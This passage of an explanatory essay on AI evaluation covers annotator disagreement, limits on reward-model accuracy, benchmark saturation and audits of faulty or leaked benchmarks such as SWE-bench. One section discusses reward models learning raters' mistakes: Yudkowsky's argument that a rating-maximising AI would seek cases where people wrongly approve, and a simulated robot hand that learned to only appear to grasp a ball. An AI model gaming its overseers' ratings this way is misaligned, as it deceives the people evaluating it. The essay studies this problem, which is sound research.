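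A vague question can also cause disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without discussing them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Accounting for chance matters when one answer is rare, because coders who mostly give the common answer will often agree by chance. In a study of commercial issues, which most of the texts were not about, pairs of the three coders agreed on 90% of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.37.

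For one study, about whether a text discusses the domestic politics of a rival country, researchers wrote a codebook with more precise definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may explain some of the increase, because the same three people coded the same texts twice. But a precise rule can turn a question of usage into something close to a question of fact. A benchmark's makers could declare that dough becomes a bagel when it goes into the oven. Their labels would then be more consistent, but a model that used the word as most people do could fail the test.

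Individual annotators also have habits that models can learn. In 2019, Mor Geva and colleagues examined three language benchmarks whose annotators had written the examples. Models did better when they also received an identifier for the annotator, and they could recognise the most productive annotators from their writing. They often did worse on examples by annotators missing from the training data. If one annotator puts "never" in most false statements, for instance, a model can use the word to detect falsehoods, and will keep scoring well as long as the same annotator wrote part of the test. Geva's team therefore recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

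For questions of opinion, these habits may be what we want to predict. In one LeWiDi dataset, four annotators rated how close in meaning two questions were, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every answer, so the competition also asked models to predict each annotator's answer separately. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that language models given examples of an annotator's earlier labels could predict that person's later ones. Combining these predictions also gave competitive estimates of how the group would divide.

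### How well language models predict the spread

Models can match the level of agreement between people more easily than they can predict how people's answers will divide. When Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the same codebooks, all but the oldest agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the models 0.29 to 0.44. The models' higher agreement in this second group doesn't show that they understood the texts better, because a model that always gives the typical answer can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

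The models also tended to disagree with people, and with each other, on the texts that divided the coders. When two of the three coders agreed about a text, the models matched the third coder about 81% to 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the models matched the third about 65% of the time. Checking where several models disagree is therefore an easy way to find texts that people should look at.

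High agreement with human raters can hide faults that the models and the raters share. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied models that rate the quality of classroom teaching, a task on which even expert raters are unreliable. Some of the models seemed "super-human" by standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models and the people.

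*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how a group's answers will split. It gave 45 models questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and the inference examples with 100 votes. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting that every answer is equally popular. If people split 80/20 and a model predicts 90/10, the model is off by 10 points, while predicting an even split would be off by 30, so the model scores about 67. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

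Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did better than their original versions on questions where people mostly agree, but worse where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning, which they say makes models concentrate their probability on one answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a similar weakness in reasoning models, which developers train on tasks with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. On texts that strongly divided people, these models predicted the split better than their ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On a random sample of texts, the results were mixed.

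The quality of a prediction also depends on how researchers ask for it. Ni and colleagues either asked a model to estimate the share of people who would give an answer, or asked it ten times for the most likely answer and counted the replies. The direct estimates were closer to the real shares in over 90% of comparisons, but the repeated answers were usually better at identifying the majority answer. A method that raises a model's accuracy can therefore make it worse at predicting how much people disagree.

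In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to name the emotion in each of 2,000 texts, and sampled 40 answers per text. The distributions of the models' answers were between 0.45 and 0.59 away from those of the human votes, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset was 0.30 away.

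Some of that distance is unavoidable, because each text had only three to five annotators. If people in general would split 60/40 and all three annotators happen to choose the more common answer, a model that predicts 60/40 is still 0.24 away. But even on texts where every annotator chose the same emotion, the general models were 0.31 to 0.56 away and the small one only 0.10, so a better sense of ambiguity can't explain most of its advantage on these texts. It had probably learned how this group of annotators uses the 28 emotion labels, just as a supervised classifier learns ImageNet's labeling conventions. In this task, though, the annotators' usage is a large part of what a model is supposed to predict.

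*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites other work from 2026 that also found that the spread of models' answers partly matched the spread of people's. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what is possible today.

### Reward models and the limit on their scores

Chatbot developers use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then scores millions of new replies, and the chatbot learns to write replies that get high scores.

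A reward model predicts human judgments that can combine all three kinds of question. A reply may state a false date, use a word in a disputed sense and strike some readers as rude, but the rater gives only one verdict on the whole reply.

The agreement between raters restricts how well any reward model can score. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The highest attainable accuracy depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If every pair of replies divides people 84/16, two raters agree 73% of the time, and a model that always picks the more popular reply matches a rater's choice 84% of the time. But if people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two raters also agree 73% of the time, and the best model matches only 73% of choices. In general, for an agreement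 rate a between two raters,

a ≤ highest attainable accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This range applies when the benchmark records one randomly chosen rater's preference for each pair. A score of 90% would need an explanation, such as leaked labels or a model that had learned particular raters' habits. Using the majority vote of several raters raises the limit, as it does for images.

Rater agreement today may be quite different from the 73% of 2022, because it depends on the raters, the instructions and how similar the replies are. Benchmark makers can also choose pairs with a clear winner. RewardBench, from 2024, includes pairs in which one reply is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other reply's code. A score of 95% on such pairs doesn't exceed any limit set by rater agreement. To judge a reward model's score, we therefore need to know how often raters agree on that benchmark's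 pairs.

Knowing which comparisons are contested would help, but models are poor at predicting this too. Ni and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies. The disagreement that models predicted had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the real disagreement. For a small model trained on the human votes, the correlation on a random sample was only 0.003. Its average error on the most divided pairs was just 0.09, half that of the best language model, but this was probably because it had learned to predict something near an even split for every pair, which is off by only 0.1 when three of five raters prefer one reply.

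### Raters who contradict themselves

The same rater may also give different answers at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, some people rated an identical exchange more than once, and one rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

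Random contradictions would mostly average out over many raters, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. A reward model trained on all the raters would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained on only the consistent ones.

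The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct. A person who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who use only the top of the scale have little room to contradict themselves, so selecting for consistency may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. Their result does show that the majority's verdict on many requests depends on which people are counted, and a reward model's accuracy score doesn't reflect this.

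People's tendency to contradict themselves also limits the accuracy of personalised reward models. If a person makes the same choice on 80% of repeated comparisons, the highest attainable accuracy for predicting their choices is between 80% and 89%, by the formula above.

### Do reward models learn raters' mistakes?

A hypothetical reward-model benchmark has 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one true reply and one false one. On 900 pairs, 90% of raters prefer the true reply. On the other 100, the false reply sounds more convincing, and 70% of raters prefer it. If the benchmark records one rater's choice per pair, a model that always picks the true reply would score 84% on average. A model that picks the false reply on those 100 pairs and the true reply on the rest would average 88%, the highest average any model could reach.

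Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made a more general version of this point in 2022. He argued that raters' errors are regular enough to describe briefly, so the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the mistakes. An AI that fully maximised those ratings would seek out cases where people wrongly approve. He thinks this would be fatal if the AI were powerful enough, and that the problem comes from the ratings themselves, whatever the training method.

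In 2015, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training from human feedback, described two systems that could learn to label videos. One predicts what a person would write. The other connects videos with descriptions much as a person's brain does, without modelling the person. They give the same answers on ordinary videos. But on a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple", the first might answer "apple" because it predicts that the person would take the money, and the second would not. Christiano suggested that a search for the shortest program would tend to find the first system, while a search for a small circuit would tend to find the second.

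In a dialogue by the writer Zack Davis, an optimistic character replies that we can't tell from the theoretical optimum which of these systems real training produces. That depends on how the network generalises, what it learned beforehand and when training stops. The character thinks today's language models look more like Christiano's second system, because they learn most of what they know from ordinary text and only a little from ratings.

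Some evidence supports each side. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. But that system learned from scratch, without the background knowledge of a language model. Rolnick's finding that networks tolerate many random wrong labels doesn't settle the dispute, which is about cases where most raters make the same mistake.

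In a closer test, OpenAI researchers in 2023 trained stronger language models on labels from a weaker one. The stronger models did better than the weaker model, though not as well as when they were trained on correct labels. More capable models generally copied fewer of the weaker model's errors, but when the researchers made those errors easy to predict, the stronger models copied many of them.

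ImageNet's mislabelled weasels support the same conclusion. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, repeated far more of the wrong ones than GPT-4o did. Both models could have learned the errors, but how many they learned depended on their training. Reward models fall somewhere between the two, because they start as general language models and then train on people's judgments.

Yudkowsky is right about the best possible predictor, as the 88% in the example shows, and Davis is right that a real model may fall short of it. But a benchmark made of raters' choices gives the highest scores to the models that come closest to that predictor. Once reward models get the 900 easy pairs right, they can score higher only by agreeing with raters about the convincing falsehoods.

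Researchers could measure how much language models learn to predict raters on questions of fact. They could collect non-experts' preferences between replies to questions with known answers, train copies of one model on increasing amounts of this data, and test each copy on new questions that most non-experts get wrong. If the copies trained on more preferences choose the wrong reply more often, they are learning to predict the raters.

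Questions of opinion have no known answer to test raters against, so it is harder to say what counts as a mistake. Asking the same question more than once can still reveal some mistakes. If a rater gives the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100, at least two of those ratings must be wrong.

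## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated and what to do about it

Most language model benchmarks consist of problems that have a correct answer, such as a physics calculation or a software bug to fix, so a model could in principle score 100%. But the best models' scores often bunch together below that. We then need to know why the scores stopped rising and whether we can still use them to tell which model is better.

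### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but could still go much higher, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five models might all score about 30% on a set of hard proofs because they share a limitation that a new kind of model could overcome.

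Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

standard error (SE) of a score s = √(s(1 − s) / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of questions, and R is the gap between the two models divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of at least 0.7 as high and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

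Normally m would be the actual number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, because otherwise the largest benchmarks would get very low values. This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 91% on ImageNet's 50,000 images and the fifth-best scores 90%:

| Effective number of images | Standard error of the gap | Saturation index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.19 points | Practically 0 |
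| 224 (the square root) | 2.8 points | 0.88 |

The same scores can make a benchmark look completely unsaturated or highly saturated, depending on the number of questions used to calculate the saturation index. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

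The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The highest possible score is usually unknown, so the index uses the best score so far instead, and the leading models are always close to that. Five models stuck at 30% can get as high an index as five models at 95%.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks. It was high for 15 and very high for 14. Together, these two groups made up 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, rising to 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the team analysed all the features together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index.

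Part of the effect of size is built into the formula. If a benchmark grows from 100 questions to 10,000 and every model keeps its score, m rises from 10 to 100, and an index of 0.90 falls to 0.35. More questions make small differences easier to detect, but this result doesn't show that large benchmarks resist saturation in any other way.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones, and multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated mainly because they were newer. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

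### How large a lead must be

If a model can recognise 91% of images of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 50,000 has a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 50,000), or 0.13 points. If a second, similar model takes the test on a separate sample, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.18 points. The scores must therefore differ by 1.96 × 0.18 = 0.35 points, or about 177 images, to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level.

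In practice, both models are tested on the same images, so a smaller lead can be enough to tell them apart. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the lead. Suppose there are 2,000 of these. If the models are equally good, each should get about 1,000 of them right, and the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. A lead of 88 images, or 0.18 points, is then enough. If the models' errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 8,190 images, and the required lead would be 0.35 points again.

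By this standard, ImageNet can still separate its best supervised classifiers. EVA-02 leads EfficientNet-L2 by 1.5 points on the recorded labels, far more than chance would produce. But only a little more than half of that lead remained in the comparison on better labels. A benchmark can separate models reliably even if part of the difference between them comes from how well they predict its labels.

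Many language benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a lead of two questions. Even if GPT-6 Astra won every question on which the two models differed, it would need six wins for the lead to be significant at the usual 5% level. If two equally good models differed on only five questions, one model would win all five 6% of the time. Vals AI reports in *GPQA Diamond* that it no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Its top three models were within 0.75 points of each other, or one and a half questions.

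### What the height of a plateau can show

Scores on some tasks level off near 100%, while scores on others stop far below it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, explains this by how much a question reveals about its answer:

reliability ceiling = 1 − H(answer | question) / H(answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(answer) is how uncertain we are about the answer before seeing the question, and H(answer | question) is how uncertain we are after seeing it. If the question fully determines the answer, the ceiling is 1.

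The reliability ceiling is on a different scale from the highest attainable accuracy. Suppose the earlier benchmark, where annotators agree on 90% of the images and split 60/40 on the rest, has two equally common answers. The uncertainty about a label is 1 bit before seeing the image and 0.097 bits on average afterwards, so the reliability ceiling is 90%, although the best model can match 96% of the labels.

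Majumdar divides the shortfall into a resolvable gap and a subjective gap. More information could remove the resolvable gap. For example, the search query that found the desk photograph would probably be enough to predict "monitor". The subjective gap remains whatever information the model gets, because the answer depends on taste or on a disputed use of words.

Majumdar looked for such ceilings in real benchmarks by combining the saturation index with the best score on each benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one had high saturation. Question-answering benchmarks varied, and some with ambiguous questions had levelled off well below a perfect score.

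This fits the theory, but other causes would produce the same pattern. Inconsistent graders or a weakness that all current models share could also keep writing scores low. A near-perfect mathematics score may mean that models have mastered the problems or that they have seen the answers.

### Why scores stop rising

The saturation index depends only on two scores and the number of questions, so it doesn't show why models get the scores they do. Suppose the five best models all score about 95% on four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, which gives all four benchmarks the same index. On the first, the models can do everything the benchmark was meant to test and make only occasional mistakes. On the second, 50 of the recorded answers are wrong. On the third, the models have memorised many answers they couldn't have worked out. On the fourth, all five models get the same 50 trick questions wrong.

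To find the cause, we have to look at the questions and collect new ones:

| Cause of the plateau | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| Mastery | Scores are near 100% after experts correct the answers, and stay there on new questions |
| Wrong or ambiguous answers | Experts who haven't seen the recorded answers often side with the models |
| Leaked test questions | Models do worse on new questions of equal difficulty, or can recite recorded answers |
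| Shared blind spots | Models fail the same questions, and experts confirm the recorded answers |

Agreement among models doesn't prove that a recorded answer is wrong, because models also share mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems and found that particular errors recurred across the models, even on individual questions. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI 100 commonsense questions, three of which no model answered correctly in any run. The questions are meant to be trivially easy for people, but *BrainBench* didn't include a formal test with human participants, so even these three need checking before we call them blind spots. When models agree on an unexpected answer, an expert still has to decide whether that answer or the recorded one is right.

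Leaked test answers can also hide errors in the answer key. A model that has memorised a wrong answer is marked correct, so a reviewer who checks only the model's failures never sees the error.

The way a test is run can also hold scores down. In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI changed how it ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by upgrading the tools and raising the limits on how much text models could process. Models' scores then rose significantly on the same problems, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Before looking for flaws in the questions, it is worth checking whether models had enough time and the right tools.

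### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. These tests came from the human programmer's original fix and serve as the recorded label.

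OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct faults in an earlier version. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate problems for a clear description and fair tests. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated why. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of it was faulty.

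For 49 of the problems, a solution had to be written in a particular way to pass the tests. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix under another name failed. For another 26 problems, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

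If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model from Anthropic has since reached 93.9%, or about 470 problems, so it must have passed at least 52 of the faulty ones even if it solved all 418 others. It might have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or learned the original fixes in training.

OpenAI found signs of such learning in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was probably added in a later version of the software, and it included the parameter in its fix.

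OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of some original fixes. Gemini did so from a problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for hints. These results make it very likely that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't measure how many points the models gained from it.

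OpenAI had a stake in the result because its competitor Anthropic had led the benchmark for most of its history. But the tests and original fixes are public, so anyone can check the examples.

The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review test-passing fixes that models had written for 95 problems. It found that many of the fixes would not be accepted into the software. Test results may therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

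When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

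A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes, can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 other broken tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the fixes before, or the engineers may have been too strict.

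### Wrong answers in science and mathematics benchmarks

The same arithmetic applies to GPQA Diamond. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the benchmark's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so it misses only about seven questions. If all 16 are invalid, it still gives the recorded answer to at least about nine of them. Random guessing among the four options would match four on average, and would match nine or more less than 1% of the time.

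That doesn't prove the answers leaked. Most readers of an ambiguous question may still choose the recorded option, and if the question's author made a common mistake, a model can make the same mistake or predict it. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the number of invalid questions. If it didn't, models earn the last few points on GPQA Diamond partly by giving the recorded answers to invalid questions.

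0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes one researcher's attempt to clean GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. The best models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. According to the article, faulty questions had held scores on GPQA Diamond to 92% or 93%. Models have now scored 96.3% on the original questions, so that was not a firm limit.

A higher score on a cleaned benchmark is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer checks only the questions that models get wrong, removing any of them raises the models' scores, whether or not the question was faulty. A fairer audit would include questions that models got right and not tell the reviewer which were which.

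MMLU is an older set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Leaks of the questions into training data may be a larger problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. In a separate test, models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions.

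Models are sensitive to wording even without a leak. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when these were rephrased. If the answers changed at random, about as many would become right as wrong, and the average score would stay the same. A fall of 7 points suggests that the original wording helped the models or that the new wording made the questions harder. Researchers could find out which by rephrasing questions written after the models' training in the same way. If scores fell just as much on those, memorisation would not be the reason.

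In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 older benchmarks and called the results platinum benchmarks. They inspected the questions that at least one of several models had answered differently from the benchmark, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. The leading models of the time still failed some of the remaining questions, including simple word problems, so errors in the benchmarks did not explain the whole plateau. Like the procedure behind ReaL, their method would miss an error if every model gave the benchmark's wrong answer.

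### Harder questions and wrong answers

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its makers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly.

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions whose recorded answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong recorded answer. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the makers keep the other 190. Correct answers to the 50 faulty questions are marked wrong, so nearly all of these stay, say 45. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to 19%. If models solved 95% of the sound questions, it would rise to nearly 50%.

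Experts reviewed the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but many errors seem to have remained. Its paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), cites a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

Hard questions are difficult to check, even for the people who run the benchmark. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath, its collection of advanced mathematics problems, and cautiously estimated the error rate at 10%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that a later audit corrected errors in 42%. The number of known errors is therefore a poor guide to the total, especially when few people can solve the problems. Scores rose after the corrections, but the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

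Models now find some of these errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The benchmark kept problems that AI could solve so that the set would be typical of research. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and software tools, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30 each.

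At first, the team had marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions and concluded that the model's answers were right. Each such error would have taken 2 points off the model's score. Two other problems left a convention open, so the team accepted the conventions the models had used. The team may have missed problems on which the model and the specialist made the same mistake, since those answers would have been marked correct from the start.

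None of the five AI agents solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The team explains that the problem's writer had information the agents lacked, and that the solution stretches the terms of the question. The shared failure is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the agents' physics ability.

TheoPhysEval also shows how much the saturation index depends on which models are included. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, missed only one problem, but the index is below 0.001, which suggests the benchmark is far from saturated, because the fifth agent solved only 21. Astra solved three problems that the second-best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, one of them would solve all three of the problems they differ on one time in four. So the benchmark can't show which of the two is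 stronger, though it can still rank weaker models.

I would call this result mastery of the kind of calculation in the benchmark. The questions were unpublished, and experts checked the disputed answers. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out every leak, because some specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions. They also point out that their benchmark doesn't test choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of physics.

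### Repairing a benchmark

If the main cause is wrong answers, the obvious remedy is to correct them. This keeps the questions and the skill they were meant to test, but it takes a lot of work. The original check of SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 reviews, and the benchmark still had at least 82 faulty problems. The later audit needed about 830 more reviews for 138 problems, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430.

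AI agents can reduce this work, because they can run the tests and inspect the code. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents were more cautious than the engineers about calling a task broken, and human labels overlapped with the agents' labels in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. As with relabelling images, the agents' suggestions might favour similar models, so people should judge at least part of the sample without seeing those suggestions.

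Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so Epoch AI had to test earlier models again on the corrected FrontierMath. A repair also doesn't fix leaks, since a model that has memorised a correct answer still gets credit for it.

Benchmark makers could publish a benchmark's known flaws even without fully repairing it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every ranking should come with the results of audits and leakage checks, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would take little work, because it only requires recounting existing answers. For SWE-bench Verified, it could leave out the 82 faulty problems and show whether a model's lead depends on them.

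### Retiring or replacing it

Retiring a benchmark is the easiest remedy, and it makes sense when models have mastered the task or the answers have leaked widely. But it ends a multi-year record of progress, and the replacement may be worse. OpenAI estimated that SWE-bench Pro had a higher share of faulty tasks than the benchmark it was supposed to replace, although the two audits used different methods.

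A benchmark that can't separate the best models can still be useful for comparing others. On TheoPhysEval, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. A developer who wants a cheap model can learn more from those scores than from the three-problem gap between the two best agents. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, which would also make it harder to drop one because of which model is winning.

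If models have mastered the old questions, writing harder ones separates the models again. This mainly takes expert time, and the new benchmark is usually small. TheoPhysEval needed more than 30 specialists for 50 problems, and the best agent solved nearly all of them before the paper came out. At a score of 90%, 50 questions give a standard error of 4.2 points, so even a good benchmark of this size can detect only large differences. Harder questions also don't fix a plateau caused by faulty reference answers, because their answers are more difficult to check.

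Testing models on new questions removes any advantage they gained from leaked ones, until the new questions leak too. OpenAI recommends that experts write new questions privately. Akhtar and colleagues doubt that secrecy alone prevents saturation, but a private test can score models fairly even if the best ones all get the same score.

### Requiring consistent success

The last remedy is to keep the questions easy but count success more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The paper tested 18 models, repeating the questions to see whether a model would succeed every time.

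The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try, and each could solve every family within four attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The drop to 86% is unsurprising in itself. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The stricter score mostly makes rare errors easier to see. Those errors matter when a program uses a model's answers unchecked, because one error in a chain of steps can spoil the result.

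Requiring consistency also spreads the top five models from within 2 points of each other on one try to 12 points apart. This overstates the gain in precision, because there are only 136 families and each counts as a single success or failure. By a rough calculation that treats the questions and families as independent, the gap between the first and fifth models grows from about 1.9 standard errors to 2.9.

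Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. We would expect this if the models shared a blind spot, since people find the questions easy. However, Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them at least once, so the exam overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

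The main drawback is having to run every question several times. Consistent scoring also makes wrong recorded answers more damaging, because one is enough to fail a whole family. If 1% of the recorded answers were wrong and scattered at random, about 4% of the families would contain one, and a model that was always right could score no more than about 96%.
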